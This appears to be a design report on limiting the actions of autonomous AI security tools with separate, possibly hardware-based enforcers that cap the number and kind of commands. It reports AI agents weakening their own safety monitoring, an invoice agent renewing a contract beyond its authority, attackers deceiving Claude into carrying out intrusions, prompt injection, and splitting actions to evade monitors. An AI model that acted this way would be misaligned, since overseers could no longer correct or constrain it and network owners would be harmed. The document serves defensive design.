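# Hardware-enforced limits on what autonomous security tools may do, with independent tamper-evident records

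## Autonomous security tools and how their authority is limited today

Autonomous security tools are programs that defend or test computer networks and take some actions without waiting for a person. They disconnect machines, disable user accounts, change firewall rules, repair faulty software, and look for weaknesses by attacking the systems they protect. Most new ones pair a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with software that lets the model search logs and issue commands.

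A tool with these powers can cause an outage by mistake, and an attacker who takes it over gains them. Owners therefore limit what it may do, usually with more software. One proposal would move part of that job into hardware. A protected component would enforce an upper limit on the tool's actions, called an action ceiling, which the tool could not raise. A separate record of those actions would reveal any later tampering. Whether this would help depends on what the tools can do today and what the software limits already stop.

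### What the tools do

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in Las Vegas in 2016. Programs competed without human help to find flaws in software, patch them, and exploit the flaws they found in rivals' systems. They could handle only the file formats and types of flaw that the contest defined. Language models have loosened that restriction. OpenAI's Aardvark, for instance, reads source code much as a human researcher would, tests each suspected flaw in an isolated environment and writes a patch.

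Other tools defend live networks. Researchers have mostly trained these by reinforcement learning, using trial and error in a simulated network. The resulting agents choose containment actions quickly but perform poorly on networks unlike those they trained on. Another group of tools attacks a network to show the owner its weaknesses, by breaking in, installing malware and moving from machine to machine. Criminals use the same techniques. In September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using its Claude model to direct ordinary penetration-testing tools against several networks at once, with little human involvement. Defenders give the speed of such attacks as their main reason for letting their own tools act alone.

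### One alert, from log entry to command

Microsoft's Defender products illustrate the privileges that autonomous security tools use. Suppose an attacker tries a few common passwords on every account in a company (password spraying) and gets into one.

The first evidence comes from sensors, which are programs that run on laptops, servers, and domain controllers (the servers that check logins across a Windows network). Sensors need high privileges on each machine just to see what is happening there. Detection software finds suspicious patterns in their reports and raises alerts.

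The alert starts the Security Alert Triage Agent, a program built on a language model. Microsoft recommends giving the agent its own identity. A customer can instead attach it to an existing user account, in which case it inherits all of that account's permissions. For this kind of alert, the agent needs permission to read Security Copilot (Microsoft's AI service for security teams), read basic security data and manage alerts. For phishing alerts, it also needs permission to read email contents.

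Each request the agent makes has to carry proof of such permissions. In most systems the proof is a token, a short message that names the holder and its rights and is digitally signed by an identity service. Signatures rely on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the data produces a very different string, and finding two inputs that produce the same string is infeasible. The signer computes the message's hash and combines it with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's owner signed exactly this message. A valid token shows that the identity service granted certain rights, but not whether the holder is using them sensibly. Someone who steals a token can often use it just as its owner could.

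The agent assigns the alert to itself, examines the evidence and reaches a verdict. It closes the alert if it finds a false alarm and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it finds a real attack. It never acts on the compromised account. Its right to manage alerts still carries a risk, because a wrong verdict can remove a real intrusion from the analysts' queue.

Either an analyst disables the account, or a separate function called automatic attack disruption does so without approval, based on combined signals from email, devices and logins. Microsoft keeps the precision of its detectors for such actions at 99% or higher, so up to one in a hundred actions may still hit the wrong target. This step involves much higher privileges. If the account is on the company's own servers, the sensor on the domain controller disables it. According to Microsoft, the sensor does this by default as LocalSystem,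 the account Windows uses to run its core services. For a cloud account, an application managed by Microsoft checks the relevant roles and then disables the account. The security team can undo either action, as can any unrelated company script that regularly re-enables the accounts of all current employees.

The language model that interprets the evidence has fairly modest rights, but the component that executes the command has nearly unlimited rights on the most sensitive server in the network. Reducing the model's permissions does not reduce what that component can do.

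### From advice to action reviewed afterwards

Security tools vary in how much they do without human approval. Some only recommend actions. Others prepare an action and carry it out once someone approves, or act alone under set conditions and pass everything else to an analyst. The most autonomous tools always act alone, and people review the log afterwards. One product can operate at several of these levels. For example, its owner may let it read logs freely but require approval before it deletes anything.

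At St. Luke's University Health Network, triage agents sort phishing alerts and save analysts more than 200 hours a month, Cloud Wars reported. Their role is close to purely advisory. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes settings that give a product more authority, in this case to remove malicious files from laptops and servers. Under "semi" automation, some or all removals wait for approval, and a request that nobody answers within seven days is treated as refused. Under full automation, the product acts and lists what it did. Full automation has been the default for new customers since August 2020. Microsoft recommends it to everyone because, it says, customers who used it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower settings. Customers mostly chose their own setting, so other differences between them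 may explain part of the gap. Even on the "semi" setting, attack disruption can act without anyone's approval.

Oklahoma's state government has gone further, according to StateScoop's *Agentic AI gives Oklahoma cyber ops a powerful but ‘scary’ tool*. For several years it ran software from the British firm Darktrace in a mode where staff confirmed its actions, then let the software act alone. The software can put any of 4,000 network devices on progressively longer time-outs, but it has no access to workstations. Michael Toland, the state's security chief, has a team of 35 and does not expect it to grow. In one recent month the software raised 3,000 alerts, 18 of them critical. Sounil Yu of the software firm Knostic thinks many organisations that give software this much autonomy without proper guardrails will be taking a dangerous gamble.

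Commercial products have moved the same way. CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, describes its Charlotte AI as having "bounded autonomy" within limits that the customer's security team sets. In July 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* announced a generally available agent that contains account attacks by itself. A few years earlier, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. It counted only systems that devise their own course of action without a human assigning the task, which presumably excluded Defender's automatic file removal.

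### Why security tools are a special case

A security tool often has control of the machine it runs on, because part of it runs in the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices and determines what every other program may access. Other agents, such as one that sorts invoices, can also do harm but rarely have this much control. If an ordinary program fails, the kernel closes it and the machine keeps running, but a failure in kernel code can stop the whole machine.

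CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists practical reasons why vendors accept that risk. A driver in the kernel can monitor new processes and file changes across the system. It can block a malicious program immediately, and it loads early enough during start-up to catch malware that runs before ordinary software.

Security tools also have unusual reach, since one console may control every laptop and server in an organisation. Their inputs include text written by attackers. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, an email or a file name, and the model may follow them. A phishing triage agent reads hostile text all day, while most agents encounter it only occasionally.

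### The outage of July 2024

A security tool can cause widespread damage without AI. On 19 July 2024 an update to Falcon, CrowdStrike's software for protecting individual machines, crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that run essential services. Television stations went off air and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. Eric Geller of Cybersecurity Dive put the damage in the billions of dollars.

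The update was a data file containing new rules for spotting suspicious messages between programs. Falcon has an interpreter that compares activity on the machine with such rules. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 input fields, but the code that called the interpreter supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because the tests and all the earlier rules had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the interpreter never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value in that field, so the interpreter read past the end of its list into invalid memory. Because the interpreter was running in the kernel, the error crashed Windows.

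CrowdStrike's program for checking these files, the Content Validator, approved this one. It also assumed 21 inputs, because it compared the file with the written definition and not with the code that would run it. Microsoft's certification process had covered the driver and the data files current at the time, but a later file could still change what the driver did. CrowdStrike also released the file without the staged rollout it has since adopted, in which an update goes to a small group of machines first.

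About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced a private preview that lets security products run outside the kernel, like ordinary applications. CrowdStrike had cautioned in 2024 that much work remained before a robust product could do without a kernel driver.

A cap on Falcon's commands would not have prevented the outage, because Falcon never issued a command to shut the machines down. Delivering the update in stages would probably have confined the damage to a small group of machines. The outage is good evidence that one vendor's mistake can spread widely, but much weaker evidence for any particular way of limiting a tool's deliberate actions.

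### The usual limits and where they run

Limits on autonomous defenders are older than language-model agents. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) designed an agent for NATO that could delete or quarantine software only on its own host computer, and only under rules of engagement. They accepted that the agent might still break that computer. Current products use a few mechanisms to limit authority, often in combination.

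| Limit | Where it runs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: written instructions to the model | In the model's own input | Injected text, or a plain error by the model |
| Permission list in the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools | Beside the model, often on the same machine | A flaw in the harness, or its takeover |
| Permission list at the target | In the identity service or the affected system | A stolen token, or an administrator's account |
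| Sandbox: restrictions on files, network and processes | In the kernel or hypervisor beneath the tool | A flaw in that layer, or harm through a permitted channel |
| Approval step | In a management console or workflow program | A misleading request, a hurried reviewer, or a changed setting |

Prompts are the weakest of these controls. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds an instruction in a repository to disable a security test. A prompt forbidding this may or may not stop the agent. A repository policy that blocks the change works even if the instruction has misled the model, so OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

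Permission lists work well for controlling which kinds of action an agent may take, such as whether it may delete mail. They usually do less to limit how much it does, so an agent allowed to disable one account may be able to disable thousands. Withdrawing permission can also take longer than expected. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave tokens valid. Revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

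A sandbox confines the tool to part of a machine. Some sandboxes depend on the ordinary kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let the tool escape. A stronger kind uses a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs beneath it, dividing one physical computer among several virtual machines and keeping them apart. An intruder who takes over the kernel inside one virtual machine still has to break the hypervisor to reach the others, but whoever controls the hypervisor can ordinarily read and alter all of them. A security tool also exists to act on other machines, so its sandbox must leave a channel open for its commands, and the most damaging commands go out through that channel.

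Requiring approval means a person reviews each action before it runs, which adds delay. The reviewer also depends on the description in the request, and OpenAI recommends that the request state the proposed effect and the exact target. For incident response, OpenAI would limit automatic action to clearly bounded containment steps that people have approved in advance.

All of these limits have settings that somebody can change. In Defender, a Security Administrator can replace the triage agent's identity or give it a different role. Microsoft specifies that any of eight roles, including Helpdesk Administrator, is enough to configure attack disruption. An intruder who captures the right account can change the limits in the settings, without breaking a sandbox or deceiving a model.

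## What an action ceiling is

An action ceiling is an upper limit on what an autonomous tool may do, and the tool cannot raise it. The term is not standard. The ceiling constrains the deciding software, meaning the model and surrounding program that choose the tool's next action. A separate component, the enforcer, checks each proposed action against the ceiling and allows or blocks it.

Similar ideas have appeared under other names. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, sets a "capability ceiling" for each task. An agent may do only what the task's approved template, the person behind the task and the agent's own service all permit, and the owners of the affected systems can narrow that further. The ceiling can shrink while the task runs but cannot grow. OpenAI uses "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an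 agent can produce before another independent decision. Silverlock's ceiling mostly limits which kinds of action an agent may take. An action ceiling also limits how many, because the number matters as much as the kind for a tool that disconnects machines.

### A ceiling for a hospital

Suppose a hospital has a network of 5,000 machines and a tool that responds to intrusions on its own. The hospital could set a ceiling along six dimensions.

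| Dimension | What it limits | The hospital's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Which commands the tool may issue | Isolate a machine from the network; disable an account |
| Target | What the tool may act on | Anything except listed life-critical devices |
| Rate | How much it may do in a short period | 20 isolations and 10 disabled accounts an hour |
| Running total | How much it may do over a longer period | 100 isolations a day |
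| Reversibility | Whether it may do things nobody can undo | Staff can undo both permitted commands |
| Duration | How long an effect may last | No limit |

Let c(a) be the cost of a proposed action a, in whatever unit the owner chooses. For isolation the obvious unit is one machine. Let B be the budget for some period, and let "spent" be the total cost of everything the enforcer has already let through in that period. The enforcer allows a only if all of these hold:

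- a is of a permitted kind;
- a has a permitted target;
- spent + c(a) ≤ B.

The enforcer then adds c(a) to spent. If the tool has isolated 18 machines in the past hour and proposes to isolate three more with one command, the total would be 21, which exceeds B, so the enforcer stops the command. Spent can never exceed B, regardless of what the deciding software proposes or in what order.

One action may have to fit within several budgets. At 20 isolations an hour, the hospital's tool would reach its daily limit of 100 in five hours. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of penetration-testing tools, recommends a cap on each call, a ceiling for the session and a cap on the model's turns, because staying within one doesn't guarantee staying within the others.

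The enforcer should count isolations over the previous 60 minutes. If it counted by clock hour, the tool could isolate 20 machines at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00. The enforcer also has to check and update the total in one step. Otherwise it could check two simultaneous requests against the same total of 19 and allow both.

The enforcer needs to know in advance how much of the limit an action will use, which is not always possible. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, set budgets for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A provider reports the full number only after a call ends, so their monitor can block the next call but not the one that breaks the budget. In one trial, it halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. A command to isolate machines usually names them, so the hospital can count them beforehand and enforce its limit exactly.

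The hospital's settings have two gaps. Disabling accounts has an hourly limit but no daily one, so the tool could disable 240 accounts in a day. Isolations never expire, so at 100 a day, a faulty tool that nobody corrected could take almost the whole network offline in 50 days. If every isolation ended after 24 hours unless a person renewed it, the tool alone could never keep more than 100 machines offline at once. But an infected machine might then reconnect because nobody renewed its isolation in time.

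Reversibility is harder to express as a number. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for checking AI agents' actions before they run, distinguishes reversible effects, irreversible ones such as a sent email, and cascading ones that trigger changes in connected systems. An owner can forbid irreversible actions or make them count more toward the limit. If wiping a machine counted as 20 isolations, the tool could wipe at most one an hour. But undoing a command does not always undo its consequences. Reconnecting a ward's computer after an hour may be too late for a patient whose drug record was unavailable.

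### Why a ceiling bounds damage but does not make decisions correct

If no permitted action does more than m units of harm per unit of budget, a tool that uses its whole budget B does at most m × B units of harm. Lowering the hourly limit reduces B. Listing the life-critical devices reduces m, because it removes the targets whose isolation could do the most harm.

This calculation doesn't depend on the quality of the tool's decisions. The hospital's tool could isolate 20 healthy laptops, leave the infected server connected and still stay within its ceiling. The bound is still worth having because it also holds when the tool has a bug or an attacker controls it. *Agentic Security* similarly argues that a compromised model can only propose actions, and every proposal still has to pass a scope check. This holds only if the check works and can't be bypassed.

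The bound also depends on three assumptions about harm. The harm assigned to each action has to reflect the action's actual effects. Separate harms have to add together without making each other worse. And the harm has to come from an action that the enforcer checks. Most of the hard cases below break one of these assumptions.

### How it differs from other limits

A permission normally doesn't depend on earlier requests, so a request to disable a thousandth account is treated the same as the first. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes static access control as rules that don't take into account the path an agent has taken so far. An action ceiling includes permissions, which list the kinds of action a tool may take and the targets it may act on, and adds a limit on the number of actions.

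An action ceiling has to hold even when the model tries to exceed it. Instructions in a prompt can't ensure this, because they make some paths more likely without checking any of them. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a tight token budget stated in the prompt. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but this training creates only a tendency to refuse, so unusual wording may get past it and replacing the model may remove it.

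A person who approves an action can judge whether it is a good idea, which a simple enforcer cannot. But approval sets no maximum, and a tired administrator could approve 5,000 isolations one after another. Silverlock cites User Account Control, a Windows feature that asked for confirmation so often that people stopped paying attention. In Silverlock's design, a person can release a risky action within the ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling of a running task.

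A security tool's sandbox has to leave a channel open, and an action ceiling limits the commands sent through that channel, which the sandbox cannot do.

Many products already count actions, usually to protect their own servers or the customer's budget. The log-analysis company Sumo Logic limits actions per hour to prevent runaway processes and abuse of its resources (*actions-limit*). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends spending limits for each cycle, task and day, enforced outside the agent's control loop. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a workflow that each user can start five times an hour, though by default the limit exempts anyone with administrator, maintainer or write access. That exemption would be a poor choice for a security tool, which often has administrator rights. The limits themselves would also need to be reconsidered, because a rate that is harmless to a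 server could be disastrous for a hospital if each action disabled an account.

### Splitting a large action into small ones

An attacker who cannot isolate 500 machines with one command may try to isolate them one at a time. A cap on the running total prevents this, while a cap on the size of each command does not. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, call this tactic temporal splitting. The agent breaks a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless, so a monitor that keeps no record of earlier steps misses it. They tested their own system against the tactic in a task made up of several financial transfers, and no attack succeeded.

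Splitting can also happen by accident. Ye and Tan describe a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The system had no limit on total spending.

A running total works only if the tool cannot reset it. If the enforcer kept a separate count for each session, the hospital's tool could isolate machines up to its limit, open a new session and start again. The count has to cover every session and survive a restart, and storing it where nobody can reset it is a separate hardware problem. Even then, a patient attacker can use the full allowance every day, so the hospital's staff still have to use the time the ceiling gives them to notice the attack.

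### A different action with the same effect

Suppose the hospital now lets its tool add firewall rules. One rule can block a whole range of addresses and cut off 500 machines. If the enforcer counts that as one firewall change, the tool has isolated 500 machines without using any of its isolation budget.

To catch this, the enforcer could work out how many machines the rule would cut off and count all 500 against the isolation budget. It would need an accurate, current map of the network, and anyone who can alter the map can make a large action look small. The hospital could instead permit only rules that block a single address, so that the size of the action is obvious from the command. This keeps the enforcer simple but makes the tool slower to respond to an attack from many addresses.

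Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, had the same problem with a system that checks the actions of general-purpose agents. A command to send money includes the recipient and the amount, so rules can constrain both, but a command to run a piece of Python code could do almost anything, and working out its effect would require analysing the program. For one set of tests, they removed the agents' main tool for running Python.

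Even a carefully designed enforcer would miss some equivalent effects. If the laboratory's software uses one account to reach its database, disabling that account could stop the laboratory while counting as only one against the ceiling. The hospital can put the account on its protected list if somebody knows about the dependency. Few organisations have a complete record of such dependencies, so this problem is only partly solvable.

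### Permitted steps that do harm together

Suppose the hospital has two domain controllers. Isolating one leaves the other working, but isolating both prevents staff from logging in. Isolating both uses only two isolations out of 20, so no practical budget would prevent it. The harm is far greater than the sum of the harms from isolating each one alone.

To stop the second isolation, the enforcer has to take the first into account. AARM gives a general way to do this. Errico represents an action as a tool, an operation, its parameters, the identities behind it, a time and a context. The context grows with every step:

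C_n = C_(n−1) ∪ {a_n, o_n, δ_n}

Here a_n is the latest action and o_n is its output. The last term, δ_n, stands for signals the system derives from them, such as how sensitive the data was or how far the agent has strayed from the user's request. A policy takes each new action and the context so far and returns one of five decisions: allow the action, deny it, modify it, ask a person, or defer it until more information arrives.

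Some actions, such as deleting a production database, are forbidden in any context. Others are normally allowed but can be forbidden in certain contexts. In Errico's example, an agent may read customer records and send email, but once it has read personal data, the policy blocks email to anyone outside the company. Context can also permit an action that would otherwise be denied, such as deleting records when the user has asked the agent to clean up test data. The hospital could use the same method to forbid isolating one domain controller while the other is offline.

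AARM does not require a numerical budget. Errico mentions unusual volume as a possible warning sign, but a system could meet all nine AARM requirements under a policy that lets a tool isolate all 5,000 machines. Adding a budget would be easy, since a running total is a small piece of context. However, AARM accumulates context within a session, so the hospital would have to keep its daily total somewhere else.

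Tiffany and colleagues compared a plain list of permitted commands with rules that also depend on what the agent has already done and read. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether each approach left any route to the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of short office tasks, the list ruled out 83–87% of attacks and the history-based rules 93–95%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and where the attacks misused commands that the task itself needed, the figures were 32% and 65%. A security tool usually needs its dangerous commands too, so the Toolathlon result is probably the better guide, although neither benchmark tests network defence.

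More than 80% of the remaining attacks depended on meaning. In one, the attacker wanted an agent summarising interview feedback to describe a rejected candidate as a strong hire. The agent would write to the right file with a permitted command, and only the content would be wrong. Tiffany and colleagues let a second language model check such content, but in their security tests they assumed that an attacker could fool it.

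Using context makes the enforcer considerably more complicated. The basic version needs a few lists and counters, while an AARM system also has to classify data, route requests to approvers and keep track of deferred actions. Errico expects fixed rules to take less than a millisecond, while measuring how far an action has drifted from the original request could add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The bigger security concern is that the system now processes documents and command outputs, some of which an attacker may have written. This enlarges its attack surface, the set of points where an attacker, or the tool itself, can send it input to try to subvert it. Errico's guarantees assume that the AARM system and the hardware and operating system beneath it are trustworthy.

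Silverlock's design keeps less history. The owner lists events in advance, such as reading protected data, and the capabilities the agent loses when each one occurs. The system withholds the data until those restrictions are in force, and they last for the rest of the task. This blocks the combination of reading and sending without judging the agent's intentions. It would not prevent the isolation of both domain controllers unless the owner had listed that too.

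### Work handed to other agents

If the hospital's tool can pass work to two other agents and each of the three has its own limit of 20 isolations an hour, together they can perform 60. Ye and Tan's conservation rule prevents this by requiring that the budgets an agent hands out add up to no more than its own. The hospital's tool could keep ten isolations an hour and give five to each of the other agents. A single counter shared by all three would also work.

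Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, each handled by a chain of three agents, and found no violations. The agents were spending tokens and nobody was trying to cheat, so the test mainly shows that the bookkeeping works.

The rule covers only agents whose actions pass through the enforcer. A compromised tool might get around it by asking another vendor's agent to make a change, or by sending a convincing request to a human technician. Errico considers the spread of an attack between agents only partly addressed, because the receiving agent cannot tell that the sender is compromised. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, now publishes the specification. Its edition, Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026), leaves requirements for coordination between agents to a planned second version.

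### Permitted commands used for a bad purpose

On 11 March 2026 an attack disrupted the global network of Stryker, a medical technology company. The attackers probably got into its console for Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their devices, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. They reportedly didn't need destructive malware, because they could reset company devices with the console's remote-wipe command, which companies routinely use on lost laptops.

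An hourly limit on wipes would have reduced the number of devices lost if it had covered the console, but it could not have distinguished the attackers' wipes from legitimate ones. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, responded by advising organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping. The second administrator can ask why a device needs to be wiped, and a ceiling still limits how many devices are lost if that person approves wipes they should have refused.

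An agent can use a permitted action for a bad purpose even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices, finds that a software subscription is about to lapse, and renews it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to sign a new contract. A narrower list of permitted kinds of action could exclude renewals, but no list could cover every unwanted commitment, and whether a payment serves the task is often a matter of judgement.

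The hospital faces the same limitation. An attacker who controls its tool can isolate the 20 most useful machines that are not on the protected list, perhaps the ones staff would use to investigate the attack. Extending the list helps a little, but the enforcer still cannot distinguish a malicious isolation from a sensible one.

### Harm by not acting

An attacker may want the tool to do nothing. If hidden text causes the tool to classify an intrusion as a false alarm, it issues no command and the enforcer has nothing to check. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has this limitation. They describe it as providing safety but not liveness, meaning that it can prevent unauthorised actions but cannot make the agent do its job.

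The hospital could raise an alarm whenever the tool stops reporting, but a compromised tool can keep sending normal status reports while it ignores the intrusion. An upper limit cannot help with this, and it can also block a needed response. If ransomware reaches a 21st machine within the hour, the enforcer will stop the tool from isolating it.

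## The argument for moving the limit out of the deciding software

An action ceiling limits damage only while the mechanism enforcing it works. Many current limits run on the same machine as the tool, or under the same administrator accounts, so an attacker who takes control of the tool may also gain control of the limit. Moving enforcement outside that machine and those accounts would force the attacker to break in twice. Whether the second break-in is harder depends on four premises, some stronger than others.

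### Attack surface, trusted computing base and compromise domain

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or extract data. For a limit on a tool's actions, the tool itself counts as a possible attacker. Hostile input can arrive indirectly, as when an attacker chooses a file's name and so reaches every program that later reads it. An agent that reads logs and emails all day therefore has a very large attack surface.

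The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the ceiling to hold. NIST's definition includes firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. "Trusted" means only that people depend on these parts, whether or not they are reliable. If the example hospital's tool counts isolations in its own harness, the TCB includes the harness, the kernel beneath it and every other program with administrator rights on that machine.

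A compromise domain is a set of components that are all compromised once an attacker takes over one of them. The nearest standard term is "protection domain". *SoK* (2024), a survey of ways to divide up software, defines compartmentalization as a policy that separates a program into two or more protection domains, plus the enforcement of that policy while the program runs. Without that enforcement, components that a design shows as separate can still belong to one compromise domain.

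Compromise can also spread in only one direction, as it does from a hypervisor to its virtual machines. For a limit to hold, control of the deciding software must not give control of the enforcer, but the reverse is acceptable.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a separate checking component is over fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time. Some of these users could write their own programs, so a malicious one could attack the operating system from inside.

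Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The list works like a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. The panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

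- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can turn it off.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The panel judged a Honeywell operating system called GCOS III by these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf with that check suspended. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Testers had also broken into it several times. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explains that such systems were easy to attack because nearly all of their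 code ran with full privileges. Every part therefore had to be correct, and an attacker could try any of the services the code offered.

An enforcer is a reference monitor that also keeps a count. Anderson's monitor checks whether a user may do something, and an enforcer must also check how many times the tool has already done it.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, repeats Anderson's three requirements almost word for word in control AC-25. Another control, SC-49, calls for hardware to separate security domains and enforce policy between them. Neither control is in any of NIST's baselines, the default sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, according to CSF Tools' *AC-25* and *SC-49*.

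Anderson also noted that the reference monitor assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protect the equipment, and that the hardware works properly. The last assumption is awkward for a proposal that relies on hardware to enforce limits.

### The four premises

The argument for a separate enforcer goes like this:

1. The deciding software reads hostile input and makes mistakes, so it will sometimes propose actions it shouldn't.
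2. A limit in the same compromise domain falls when the deciding software falls.
3. A separate enforcer with a narrow interface offers an attacker fewer ways in.
4. Every route from the tool to an effect passes through the enforcer.

If all four are true, someone who subverts the tool still can't exceed the ceiling without breaking the enforcer, which should be harder.

Burak Oktenli, a researcher on authority in autonomous systems, made a similar case for the US military in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Oktenli is concerned that a machine can finish an action before anyone can intervene, leaving a commander responsible for a decision the commander never made.

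Oktenli would have a mechanism outside the model decide whether each action is authorised. High-stakes actions would wait for a fixed period and abort if authorisation didn't arrive. The tool would also have less freedom against more critical targets. Oktenli discusses hardware in only one sentence, which says that anchoring the check in hardware that the system does not control "hardens it further".

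That sentence makes a separate claim from the rest of the article. None of the four premises is about hardware. They support putting the enforcer in a different compromise domain, which can be done in several ways without special hardware, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think an ordinary server is enough.

### The deciding software will sometimes be wrong

The evidence for this premise is very strong. The attackers who used Claude in 2025 persuaded it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and by Oktenli's account Claude then did most of the work of intruding on about thirty organisations. Oktenli argues that safeguards inside a model have the same weaknesses as the model, because anyone who can influence the model's input can also influence what it treats as permitted.

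A tool can also misbehave without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Models may improve until they are very hard to fool, which would make an enforcer less valuable. But the argument holds even if they fail only occasionally, because a tool that works across thousands of machines can do a lot of damage with one bad decision.

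### A limit that falls with the tool

NIST has long asked owners to isolate security functions from everything else, in a catalogue control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-3*. This isolation matters for a tool that controls its machine's kernel, because the tool can read and change the memory of any ordinary program on that machine, including one that counts the tool's actions. An attacker who controls the tool could set the count back to zero.

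But fooling a model is different from taking over the program around it. The model only produces text, so if hidden instructions in an email lead it to request 500 isolations, a counter in the harness can block every request after the 20th, even though the two run side by side. Prompt injection is probably the most common way to subvert these tools, so the objection applies to many cases. For an agent that can only read and close alerts, a well-written check in the harness may be enough.

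The objection fails when the model's permitted actions let it reach the harness. An agent that can run commands as an administrator can edit the file that holds its own limits, or stop the program that checks them, without finding a flaw in the harness. Security tools often have this kind of access, and the more they have, the less an owner should rely on a limit that runs alongside them.

### Fewer ways into the enforcer

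The deciding software has to read whatever the network produces, including text from attackers. The enforcer can work with much less input. To isolate a machine, it needs the machine's name and proof that the request came from the tool.

This makes Anderson's third requirement achievable. Suppose a request to the hospital's enforcer contains only a machine's number, and the enforcer keeps one hourly count and one daily count. With 5,000 possible requests, 21 possible hourly counts (0 to 20) and 101 possible daily counts, there are about 10.6 million combinations. A computer could test all of them, whereas nobody can test a language model on every email it might receive. A real enforcer would have more cases, since it has to reject malformed requests and keep a list of recent times to count over a rolling hour, but it would still be a tiny program compared with an operating system.

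An attacker who controls one part of a program can use its interface with another part to attack that part too. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2022) studied this problem with a test tool called ConfFuzz, which takes two communicating parts and treats one as malicious and the other as the victim. ConfFuzz alters the function arguments, return values and shared data that pass between them, and looks for vulnerabilities. A developer who splits a program in two without checking what passes between the halves may leave the protected half open to attack.

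The study split existing programs at arbitrary boundaries, and most of the programmers had never expected an attack from the other side. A purpose-built enforcer with short, fixed-format requests should do better, though one that a vendor carves out of an old product might not. The advantage also shrinks if the enforcer has to read documents to judge the context of an action, as an AARM system does.

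### Every route has to pass through the enforcer

The simplest way to keep a tool from bypassing its enforcer is to give credentials only to the enforcer. To disable an account, for example, the tool must send a request to the enforcer, which either rejects it or issues the command under its own identity. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* (2026) describes a version of this method that the company uses to contain its own test agents. A separate program adds passwords and keys to the agent's outgoing requests, so the agent never has them and cannot leak them.

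This is the weakest premise for security tools, because parts of them already run with extensive privileges on the machines they protect. For example, the Defender sensor on a domain controller can disable an account without a credential from elsewhere, so whoever controls the sensor can bypass the enforcer.

The hospital could put the enforcer between its central console and its sensors, and have the sensors obey only commands that the enforcer has signed. An attacker who took over the console, or the model behind it, could then isolate no more than 20 machines an hour. Taking over a sensor would still let the attacker do anything on that sensor's machine, which may be tolerable if the machine is a laptop. But an attacker who controls a domain controller can disable any account in the hospital, so the model should run on a different machine, and the domain controller's sensor should accept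 as little input as possible.

A faulty update, like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage, also bypasses the enforcer. An intruder who uses an administrator's account to issue commands directly bypasses it too.

So an owner can honestly claim a limit only on actions that have to go through the enforcer, and should list any that don't.
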